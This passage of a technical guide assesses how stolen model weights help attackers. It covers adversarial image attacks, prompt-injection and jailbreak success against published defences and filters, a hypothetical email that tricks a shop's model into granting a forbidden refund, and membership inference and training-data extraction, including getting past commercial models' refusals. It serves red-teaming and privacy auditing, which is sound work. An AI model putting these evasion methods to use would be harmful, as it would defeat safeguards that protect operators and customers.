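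The attack became known for breaking defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. Previous attacks succeeded against this defence only 0.5 per cent of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's succeeded every time. The defence had made adversarial examples hard for the older methods to find but had not removed them. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a test of stolen weights falsely reassuring.

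### Attacks without the weights

An attacker doesn't have to estimate the full gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to a service that returns probabilities. It replaces the logits with the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ from one another by the same amounts as the logits. In each round, it picks 128 input values, estimates the gradient for only those values and adjusts them. For large images, it searches for a 32-by-32-pixel pattern and enlarges it to fit.

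On CIFAR-10, attacking without the weights worked almost as well as attacking with them. Targeted attacks succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the white-box version, with changes of nearly the same size, though each took about four minutes instead of ten seconds. Larger images were harder to attack. The program needed 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, before it first got the Inception v3 network to classify one difficult image of a bagel as a grand piano.

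*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses no gradients. It first covers the picture with thin vertical stripes, raising or lowering the colour values in each by the full permitted amount. It then picks a square at random, raises or lowers each colour inside it by that amount, and queries the model for new probabilities. It keeps the change if the correct answer's lead has shrunk and undoes it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The shape matters because image networks process pictures in small square patches. On one network, changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339.

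Some services return only a label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an attack for these services. It starts with a picture that the model gets wrong, such as a copy of the original buried in noise. The program moves this picture towards the original by repeated halving until it sits just on the wrong side of the boundary between two answers. It then tries many small random changes, records which ones flip the label, and averages the results to estimate the direction of the gradient. It takes a step in that direction, moves back towards the original by halving, and repeats the process. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, about 70 per cent of the adversarial pictures stayed within 8 brightness steps of the original. An earlier label-only attack took 20,000 queries to reach the same result.

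The table gives results for untargeted attacks on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, as run by Chen and colleagues | Weights | Inception v3 | None | 100% |
| ZOO | Probabilities | Inception v3 | About 384,000 at most | 88.9% |
| Square Attack | Probabilities | Inception v3 | 197 on average, 10,000 at most | 99.7% |
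| HopSkipJump | Label only | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | About 50% |

The rows allow different amounts of change, so they don't form a strict ranking. Square Attack could change every value by nearly 13 brightness steps, and the figure for HopSkipJump includes changes of up to 16. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the total change as small as it can, and the total change in ZOO's successful pictures was about three times as large.

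An attacker can also craft inputs without querying the target. He builds a substitute model, uses its gradients to craft the inputs, and hopes that they also fool the target. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a substitute of the same architecture as the target, which favours the method. With the fast gradient sign method and a large ε, 76.1 per cent of the untargeted pictures transferred, meaning that the target also misclassified them, but only 11.5 per cent of the targeted ones led the target to choose the same wrong category as the substitute.

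### What the weights add for image models

Stealing the weights of an ordinary image classifier hardly improves the chance that an untargeted attack will succeed. Square Attack, which doesn't use the weights, fails on only 3 pictures in 1,000. It usually needs fewer queries than an ordinary customer might send, so limiting the number of requests would not stop it.

The weights matter more if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that on CIFAR-10 the targeted version of its attack needs 5,000 to 10,000 queries to make changes as small as a white-box attack does. On ImageNet its changes were still larger after 25,000 queries. At 20,000 queries the median change was about 11 units of distance, compared with an average of 0.96 for the targeted white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

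Stolen weights also matter more if the model has some resistance to crafted inputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand PGD. The attack cut the network's accuracy to 88.25 per cent, almost the same as the 88.13 per cent achieved by the best white-box attack. It used up to 50 attempts of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries, on each picture. An outsider could match the thief's result only if the service allowed that many queries, while the thief can run them on his own copy.

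Mądry and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They attacked their defended CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, once using its own weights and once using a copy that they had trained separately in the same way. Accuracy fell from 87.3 to 50.0 per cent with the network's own weights and to 64.2 per cent with the copy, so an attacker without the weights caused about three fifths of the drop that one with them did. That attacker would still need to know the architecture, the data and the training method, which someone could learn by stealing the dataset and the code but not the weights. When the substitute was a network trained without any defence, accuracy stayed at 86.0 per cent.

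Those scores date from 2017 and are too old for judging a present-day defence. RobustBench, a public benchmark, ranks image defences by their current scores against a common set of attacks. The general lesson from that research still holds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training on a fixed set of attack inputs fails against new ones. Image models have gained meaningful resistance only from training that computes new attacks as it goes, and only against the kinds of change used in that training.

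### Why gradients help less with language

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by 0.016, but can change text only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to shift that list to raise the loss. Almost none of the shifted lists correspond to a token, and the nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts what the model will do. The gradient still gives the attacker a rough idea of which tokens to try.

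Greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient to improve a short run of tokens added to a request. At each step, the program uses the gradient to find promising replacements for each token, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single replacements. Nasr and colleagues put the method at 500 steps of 512 trials each, so it takes 256,000 runs of the model, whereas an exhaustive search would be impossible.

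By October 2025 Nasr and colleagues no longer thought this the best approach. They called gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work on the text directly. They attacked 12 published defences against two problems, users who talk a model out of its rules and outsiders who hide instructions in documents that the model reads. They used four kinds of attack:

- gradient attacks, which need the weights
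- reinforcement learning, in which one language model proposes texts and learns from how well they score
- search, in which a program keeps the most successful texts and asks a language model for variations
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition.

Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of them. Against RPO, a defence that adds protective text to the prompt, the gradient attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time and reinforcement learning 98 per cent. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors together solved all of them.

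Three of the four methods need no gradients, and they were enough to break nearly every defence, so an attacker who is skilled at writing prompts may gain little from being able to compute the model's gradients. These figures don't prove that gradients are useless for text, however. The researchers chose for each defence the attack they expected to work best, so most defences never faced all four, and hundreds of people together put in more effort than one program.

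Knowing how the defence works had a clearer effect. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The search attack beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without details of this design and 95 per cent of the time with full details. For a language product, the code and the serving configuration may therefore be worth protecting as carefully as the weights.

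### What a private copy changes

Even where gradients add little, a stolen copy lets the attacker test inputs in private. Suppose he wants an email that makes the mail-order shop's model draft a reply granting a refund against the shop's rules, and finding one takes 256,000 trials. If the shop accepts 50 emails a day from each customer, one account would need 14 years. On a copy of the model that handles 100 trials a second, the same trials take 43 minutes.

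Even if the outsider opens more accounts or finds a cleverer method, every failed attempt goes into the shop's prompt log, where staff may read it, block the sender and warn the engineers. The thief tests offline and sends the shop only the email that worked. MITRE's point that offline work is hard to detect is therefore strongest for attacks that need many trials, and matters much less for an image classifier that can be fooled within a few dozen queries.

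Success on the copy may not carry over to the product, however, because the weight file contains none of the product's hidden instructions or filters. Image products may resize or compress a picture first, which can wipe out very small changes. Even saving a picture in whole brightness steps slightly weakened Carlini and Wagner's attacks, though they could repair the damage with a further search. The chance of success against the product is

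P(success) = P(fools the model) × P(passes the filters, given that it fools the model).

If 90 per cent of the attacker's emails fool the model inside the product and a fifth of those get past the filters, 18 per cent succeed. An attacker who sends ten emails then has an 86 per cent chance that at least one gets through, provided the filters treat each email independently. The real chance is probably lower, because a filter that blocks one email is likely to block similar ones.

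Filters are often machine-learning models too. Nasr and colleagues tested four that try to detect hidden instructions. Their search attack got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. The attack program had access to each filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't see. Someone who stole the shop's serving configuration could run the filters beside the model and see the same scores. If the shop uses a published filter, the attacker can download it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend such filters as one part of a defence because they stop careless attackers.

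### A test plan

A defender can test how much stolen weights would help an attacker by having two teams attack the same model, one with an ordinary customer's access and one with a copy of the weights.

1. State the attacker's goal in a form that a person can check, such as a draft that promises a refund the rules forbid. "Makes the model misbehave" is too vague to score. For a classifier, test targeted and untargeted attacks separately, since the weights help more with targeted ones.
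2. Fix the permitted change. For pictures this can be a number, such as 8 brightness steps for every value. Text has no natural equivalent, so the rule might be that the email stays under 300 words and that a clerk would take it for a real customer's.
3. Give both teams the same computing time and the same number of working days. Nasr and colleagues leave the attacker's computing power unlimited, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Comparing a thief with an outsider requires a limit. Record the success rate at several points along the way, such as 100, 1,000 and 100,000 trials, because the two may end level after very different numbers of requests.
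4. Keep the request limits, logging and account bans switched on for the team with customer access. The team with the weights may use any method, including every attack that needs only queries, and at the end it sends its finished inputs to the real product. The theft adds the difference between the two teams' success rates on the product. Also count how many requests each team sent there and whether anyone noticed. With 200 inputs per team and success rates of 80 and 90 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a gap of 5 points could be chance.
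5. If the administrator's account also opens the filters and hidden instructions, repeat the test with those included in the copy.

A low success rate for the team with the weights may only mean that its attack was poor. Several results should make a defender suspicious:

- A query attack does better than a gradient attack. The team with the weights could have run the same query attack on its copy, so it should never do worse. On one network for handwritten digits, PGD with 100 random starts left an accuracy of 36.0 per cent, which suggested some resistance, and Square Attack left 2.4 per cent.
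- The model's score keeps falling as the attack gets more tries. On that same network, PGD left 69.2 per cent after one start and 51.3 per cent after ten, so there was no reason to stop at a hundred.
- The model survives changes that nothing could survive. Mądry and colleagues point to earlier work that reported 70 per cent accuracy when an attacker could move each value by 0.7. Moving each value by 0.5 is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey.
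- Inputs crafted on an undefended version of the model also fool the defended one. Carlini and Wagner proposed this as a simple check, and it was enough to break defensive distillation.
- The attack inputs come from a fixed list. Two defences that let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's standard attacks let through more than 95 per cent once Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack to them.
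- Another model decides whether each attack succeeded, and nobody checks its verdicts. An attack can fool the judge as well as the target, so Nasr and colleagues went through their successes by hand.

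## Measuring what training data can be recovered from the weights

A thief who copies the mail-order shop's weights but not its customer emails can still try to find out what the emails contained. He can use membership inference to judge whether the shop trained on a text he already has, or training-data extraction to try to get the model to produce text he doesn't have. Both rely on memorisation, which means that training on a particular record has made the model assign it a much higher probability than it otherwise would. A defender who measures memorisation can decide whether the weight file needs the same protection as the emails.

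Learning that a record was in the training data often reveals little. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that the attacker must already have the whole record, so auditors mostly use the test as a simple measure of leakage. Confirming membership does more harm when the dataset's subject is sensitive. If the shop trained a model only on complaints about incontinence products, anyone who showed that a customer's email was in the data would also learn what she had bought.

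### From the loss to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be one of them. The loss test sets a threshold and classifies every record with a loss below it as training data. The test can wrongly flag records that any model would predict well. A sentence such as "Thank you for your email" has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

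Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried the loss test on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, using the other half as non-members. The test was right about 60 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. None of the 1 per cent with the highest loss were in the training data, as the test predicted. An attacker could therefore use the test to rule pictures out, but hardly ever to confirm that a picture was in the training data.

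Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, judges each record against its own difficulty:

1. The attacker gathers data like the training data and trains many shadow models, which are imitations of the target. He draws each one's training set at random, so that every candidate record is in half of them.
2. He runs each shadow model on the record and notes p, the probability it gives to the correct answer. He converts this to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because values of φ roughly follow a bell curve and values of p do not.
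3. He computes the mean and variance of φ twice, once for the shadow models trained with the record and once for those trained without it. This gives him two bell curves.
4. He runs the target model on the record and compares the heights of the two curves at the φ he observes:

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. He calls the record a member if Λ is above a threshold, which he sets high enough to keep false alarms rare.

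For example, φ might average 4 for one picture in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model gives 4.2, a confidence of 98.5 per cent, then Λ is e^2.4, or about 11. This is fair evidence of membership. For an easier picture, the averages might be 6 and 5.8, with the same standard deviation. If the target model gives 6, a confidence of 99.8 per cent, then Λ is 1.02 and the attacker learns almost nothing about membership, although the loss is lower than for the first picture.

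With 256 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues got these results:

| Training data | Average accuracy, loss test | Average accuracy, LiRA | Members found at 0.1% false alarms, loss test | Members found at 0.1% false alarms, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

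Training one CIFAR-10 model took six minutes, so training 256 takes about a day. The attacker can also train only models whose training data excludes the record, before he knows which records he will test. This version of the attack identified 7.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 records used in training, at the same false-alarm rate.

Stolen code and settings help the attacker build better shadow models, but the attack is possible without them. It worked best when the shadow models matched the target. A wrong guess about how the developer had shifted and flipped the training pictures hurt it most, while a wrong architecture mattered less. Against a published ResNet-34, using the wrong architecture reduced the share of training-set members found from 5 to 4 per cent.

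Unusual records are much more exposed than typical ones. When Carlini and colleagues added mislabelled pictures to the training data, the two bell curves for those pictures lay much further apart than the curves for ordinary pictures. A long complaint sent to the shop in Welsh may be easy to identify as training data even if the average email is not.

### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

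Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that try to determine whether a person's data was used in training. One is certain about 0.1 per cent of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the share of members a test correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly labels very few non-members as members (a low false-positive rate).

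The false-positive rate matters so much because most candidates are usually non-members. An attacker has 100,000 emails from another company's leak, and the shop trained on 1 per cent of them. His test finds 10 per cent of members and raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of non-members. It flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so the share of flagged emails that are members is

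100 / (100 + 99) ≈ 50 per cent.

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the attacker would flag the same 100 members but also 990 non-members, so only 9 per cent of his flags would be right. A reader who has only a published accuracy figure can't tell these cases apart.

### Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

All the tests so far use only the loss or the confidence, which an outsider can compute if a service returns probabilities. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that nothing else in the weights helps. They assumed that training produces the weights θ with probability

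P(θ) ∝ exp( −(1/T) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) ),

where the sum runs over the losses on all the training records and T measures how random the training is. The best test of membership divides the probability of θ if record z was in the data by its probability if z was not. Under this assumption the other records' losses cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

[ τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z) ] / T.

Here τ(z) is the typical loss on z among models trained without z. The formula depends on the weights only through the loss ℓ(θ, z), so an attacker who can compute that loss from a service's output does as well as one who has the weights file.

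Even if the assumption holds, the result applies only to attackers who see the loss for the correct answer, which is what "black-box" means here and is the second degree of access. Such an attacker also needs a good estimate of τ(z), which usually requires training other models. A customer who sees only the shop's drafted replies has neither the loss nor this estimate.

Suri and colleagues dispute this assumption. The formula for P(θ) suits a training method whose steps shrink towards zero and whose noise has a particular form, but engineers ordinarily use steps that stay fairly large and stop after a limited number of them. They derive the distribution of weights for that kind of training, under assumptions of their own, such as a loss that is roughly quadratic near its minimum. The best test then also depends on gradients and on the Hessian, the table of rates at which each part of the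 gradient changes as each weight changes, and an attacker can compute these only with the weights.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, reasoned that training pushes the gradient for each training record towards zero, so these records should be recognisable by their gradients. They trained a second network to identify them. On a published CIFAR-100 classifier, it was right 74.3 per cent of the time, against 54.5 per cent for an attack that used only the classifier's outputs. An attack that used only activations did no better than the one that used only outputs.

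That 20-point gain is in average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues list as an open question whether gradients still help when false alarms must be rare. Suri and colleagues rank the gradient attack below LiRA but do not include it in their own comparison.

A new test, the inverse Hessian attack, estimates how far a record would have moved the weights during training and whether it would have moved them in the same direction as the other records. It adds these estimates to the record's loss. The table gives the share of training records found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

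| Dataset | LiRA, outputs only | Inverse Hessian attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| MNIST (odd or even digits) | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The large gain appears on only one of the three datasets, and the inverse Hessian attack also requires knowing every other record in the training set. Suri and colleagues report that it performs far worse without them. To separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of knowing those records, they ran an output-only attack with the same knowledge on a smaller version of Purchase-100. They compared the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member of the training set higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. The inverse Hessian attack scored 0.791 and the output-only attack 0.737. LiRA, which did not have the other records,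 scored 0.767. Access to the weights therefore probably helped, but only slightly on this measure.

The method is also hard to scale. The shop's model has 100 million weights, so its Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries and would take up 40 petabytes at four bytes each. An approximation avoids storing the full matrix, but it took 85 seconds per record on a two-layer network.

The attack requires every training record except the one in question, and few thieves would have them. An insider might, if a customer had made the shop delete her email and he had the remaining emails and the weights trained before the deletion. The developer's own auditor is more likely to have the necessary records, and Suri and colleagues present the attack as an auditing tool.

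Researchers still disagree about how much an attacker gains from having a model's weights as well as its outputs. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) repeats the argument that outputs are nearly enough and studies only black-box attacks. *ImpMIA* (2025) takes the opposite view and presents a test based on mathematical conditions that a network's final weights should satisfy after gradient descent. Sablayrolles and colleagues' theorem does not cover ordinary training, so a defender can't cite it as proof that stolen weights are harmless. However, none of these experiments shows that a thief with only the weights of a large model can do much better than a good loss-based test.

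A practical advantage of stealing the weights is that the thief can compute the exact loss on any text in one run. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes an attack for services that return only text. The attacker must request many continuations and estimate each word's probability from how often that word or a similar one appears. By simple counting, an outsider would need about 10,000 samples to estimate a probability of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and would need a separate estimate for each word in an email.

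### Language models trained on large datasets

Most of the results above come from small models trained many times over the same data, whereas large language models often go through their data only once. When membership inference failed on these larger models, researchers could not tell whether the attacks were weak or the models revealed little about which records were in their training data. Finding out would have required training hundreds of shadow models of that size, which costs too much.

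For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on public web text. They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models, which they call reference models.

| Model size | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million weights | One pass, 20 tokens per weight | 0.699 |
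| 1,018 million weights | One pass, 20 tokens per weight | 0.553 |
| 44 million weights | One pass over the whole dataset | 0.620 |
| 44 million weights | Two passes over half of it | 0.744 |
| 140 million weights | Ten passes | 0.797 |

With one pass over the usual amount of training data, no model reached 0.7. Model size made no consistent difference under those conditions, but repetition did. Records from late in training were easier to identify than early ones, and longer records were often easier to identify than shorter ones. Many individual verdicts were close to chance, and a different random order of the training data could reverse them.

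Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores for one model, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so choosing 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If only 1 per cent of candidates were members, as with the leaked emails, about 2.5 per cent of the records flagged on the same evidence would be members.

The shop can't assume that its own model is as safe. At 20 tokens per weight, the model would need 2 billion training tokens, but 200,000 emails of 200 tokens each provide only 40 million. An engineer would probably make up the difference by making many passes over the same emails. Hayes and colleagues found that risk rose faster over the first few passes when the dataset was small.

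### The exact probability of a chosen text

For extraction, researchers usually take 100 tokens of training text and split them into a prefix of 50 and a suffix of 50. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this as the common set-up. The test is whether the model continues the prefix with the suffix. With the weights, one run gives the suffix's 50 token probabilities, and their product is the chance that it does:

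P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

If the 50 probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.9, their product P is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. An attacker who can only sample has a probability of 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ of seeing the suffix at least once in n attempts, so he needs about 135 attempts for an even chance. The number of attempts is very sensitive to the mean. At a mean of 0.99, the suffix appears in 61 per cent of attempts, while at 0.5 an even chance takes nearly 800 trillion attempts.

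The figure of 135 assumes that the service picks each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Some services let customers turn this randomness off, so the model always picks the most likely token. If every correct token is the most likely one, the model produces the whole suffix on the first attempt. If another token is more likely at even one step, the output departs from the suffix, and the customer can't tell whether the suffix had a probability of 0.5 per cent or almost zero. A thief who has the weights can compute that probability directly.

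A thief needs the suffix before he can compute its probability, so scoring a text does not by itself discover it. He gets closer to discovery when he knows most of a record and only has to fill a gap. Sablayrolles and colleagues mention earlier work that searched for a secret number by comparing the probabilities of one sentence with different numbers in it. If a thief wants the six-digit order number in a customer's email, he can score all million candidates on his copy of the model in under three hours at 100 trials a second. The search works only if the model has memorised the number. Otherwise, the highest-scoring candidate will probably be wrong.

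A model can assign a high probability to text it has not memorised. Any model trained on the shop's letters would find the shop's standard paragraph on returns likely, even if the email in question were left out of its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore sets a threshold by scoring similar text from outside the training data, and counts a sequence as extracted only if its probability exceeds that threshold. It criticises earlier claims based on sequences too short to rule out coincidence, or on prompts that already contained the answer.

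### Extracting whole books

Famous books make a convenient test because researchers can check a model's output against the printed text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with public weights for memorisation of 200 books, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for some titles. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it reproduced nearly the whole book with no random sampling.

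An average over many books would have hidden that case. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, but warns that these figures are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data. A bestseller probably appears many times in web data, in whole or in quotations, while a customer's email normally appears once, unless later messages in the thread quote it.

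*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models that the researchers could access only as customers. They first gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the real text, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers found a way around their refusals, and extraction did not always succeed.

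An outsider can therefore sometimes recover long memorised texts without the weights, but has to get past refusals and work within the settings the service allows. A thief with a copy of the weights can supply any prefix, choose any sampling method and measure the probability the model assigns to a text, even one that never appears in its output.

### Approximating the dataset

A competitor may want data that will train a model as good as the victim's, rather than any particular record. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find such data when a developer has trained an existing model further on private data. The method needs the weights from before and after the further training. It uses gradients to select, from a large collection of public text, documents that would change the original model in a similar way to the private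 data.

A model trained on the selected documents reached 80 per cent accuracy on AG News, a news-sorting task, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark. On MSMARCO, a set of web documents, training on the selected documents lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, and an expert model scored 2.0. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower is better. The method closed about two thirds of the gap to the expert result on AG News and about three quarters on MSMARCO.

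The selected documents need not come from the private dataset, so the experiment shows that a thief could recover some of the dataset's commercial value, not that he could read customers' emails. The method also depends on public text that resembles the private data, which is easier to find for news than for a shop's correspondence. If the developer started from a published model, the thief already has access to one of the two sets of weights. Further checkpoints and logged gradients can reveal more.

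### An audit with planted records

Defenders can measure memorisation better than any thief because they control the training. They can plant invented emails in the training data, then test how well someone with the weights could detect that the model was trained on them.

1. She prepares 21,000 invented emails that resemble real ones in length and style, some of them unusual, since unusual records are more exposed. Each contains an invented detail, such as a phone number. A random draw puts 1,000 in the training data, and the other 20,000 stay out. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, uses a similar design, in which each planted document has a partner of matching length and difficulty and a coin flip decides which one stays out.
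2. Before training, she gives a simple classifier the texts alone and has it try to tell the two groups apart. It should do no better than chance.
3. She trains the model as usual, and also trains a reference model on the same data without the planted emails. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains why she needs one: a text that is likely under both models is merely easy, while a text that is likely only under the target suggests memorisation. Each email's score is its loss per token under the reference model minus its loss under the shop's model. An email with losses of 2.9 and 2.1 scores 0.8, and a stock reply with 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.1.
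4. A thief would not have that reference model, so she repeats the scoring with what he might have, such as an earlier release or a similar public model, and once with no reference at all. The OLMo 2 study also compares several levels of access. The exact reference gives the most cautious estimate, and the others come closer to a real theft.
5. She uses 10,000 of the emails that stayed out to set a threshold that only ten of them exceed, which is a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. She then counts the false alarms among the other 10,000, because a threshold always looks good on the records that someone used to choose it.
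6. For extraction, she computes the exact probability of each planted detail given the text before it, and compares it with the probabilities of details in the emails that stayed out.

Suppose the test finds 100 of the 1,000 planted emails and raises ten false alarms among 10,000 emails outside the training data. The detection rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 12 per cent. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because ten false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. In the example of the leaked emails, the share of correct flags would then lie between about 35 and 68 per cent, even if the detection rate were known exactly. With only 1,000 emails outside the training data, the expected number of false alarms would be one, which is too few for a useful estimate of the rate.

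These intervals describe one training run. Hayes and colleagues found that verdicts on individual records changed with the random order of the data, so a second run is worth doing if the budget allows. Between audits, the defender can monitor the ratio of test loss to training loss. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that this ratio closely follows LiRA's success. The ratio is a warning sign but can't replace the audit, because Carlini and colleagues found that one model was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

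### When members and non-members differ

Without a random draw, an audit can produce a high score that doesn't measure memorisation. Suppose the defender skips the planting and treats emails from before March as members and later ones as non-members. In March the shop introduced a new returns form, and 60 per cent of the later emails mention it. Labelling every email that doesn't mention the form as a member gives an AUC of 0.8 without running the model. The loss test will also seem to work, regardless of what the model has memorised, because the words about the form are new to it.

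Hayes and colleagues note that several published attacks on language models reported AUCs of about 0.8 on data split by date, but that such attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled tests. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) identifies two other causes of inflated scores. Collecting non-members separately may involve a slightly different procedure, which leaves traces in the text. Two groups that look alike on average can also differ in their most unusual records, which matter most when false alarms must be rare.

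The check in step 2 catches much of this. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied a similar check to recent benchmarks for text and images and found that most failed, with only one mostly unaffected. Some evidence for the text-only attack described above comes from WikiMIA, a benchmark that uses older Wikipedia articles as members and newer ones as non-members, so part of the attack's reported success may come from differences in date. A classifier's failure to separate the groups is reassuring, but a better classifier might succeed, so the random draw is the stronger safeguard.

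Outsiders usually can't draw a proper sample of non-members, meaning records the model wasn't trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without such a sample nobody can establish an attack's false-positive rate, however good the attack. This is a problem both for a customer who claims from a loss test that the shop trained on her email and for a thief who wants to be sure of his results.

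### Why a failed extraction proves little

A defender who prompts the model with the beginnings of some real emails and sees nothing familiar cannot conclude that the weights are safe, because this test usually fails even on text that was in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports giving several open models the opening of a passage known to be in their training data and checking whether they produced its next 50 tokens. For passages that occurred once in the data, between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent of attempts succeeded. For passages with at least ten copies, the rate was 2.8 per cent in OLMo 3 and 45 and 48.5 per cent in two other models, though each of the two higher figures is based on only 26 prompts.

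If an email is thought equally likely to have been in the training data or not, and 99.1 per cent of attempts fail even for emails that were, one failure lowers the probability that it was in the data only from 50 to 49.8 per cent. Repeating the attempt adds little. With one of the models, 2.15 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 3.1 per cent of prompts succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Prompts that worked tended to work repeatedly, and the rest nearly always failed.

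Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA, a membership-inference attack, can correctly identify records as likely training data even when they are impractical to extract. Of the records it scored highest, 713 were in the training data, and none was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. An exact-match test also misses a passage that the model reproduces with one comma changed.

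The defender can get a more useful negative result from the planted emails. If none of the 1,000 invented details has a probability above the threshold, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of such details would exceed it. This limit applies only to emails like the planted ones, with the same number of copies and the same prefixes, so a complaint that occurs 40 times in quoted replies needs a separate test.

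## Assessing leaks from checkpoints, gradients, logs and hyperparameters

Finished weights reflect a whole training run, so any one training example, such as an email, usually leaves only a faint trace in them. Other files in the repository cover less of the training, sometimes a single step, and can reveal much more. A saved gradient may contain the exact input that produced it. An attacker can also use two checkpoints and a settings file to recover a gradient that nobody saved, so a defender has to assess these files together as well as individually.

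### Reading an input from a gradient

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of numbers b, called the bias:

y = W·x + b

Row i of W and entry i of b produce the output yᵢ. If δᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as yᵢ changes, the two parts of the gradient are

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ.

Dividing the first by the second leaves xⱼ. Suppose a training step used one record, and the saved gradient is (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) for one row of weights and 0.5 for the matching bias. The input was

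(1.5, −0.5, 1.0) / 0.5 = (3, −1, 2).

The attacker can calculate this directly, without the weights. If the bias gradient is zero, he can use another row of the weight gradient. If the layer has no bias, the row still gives him the input up to an unknown scale factor.

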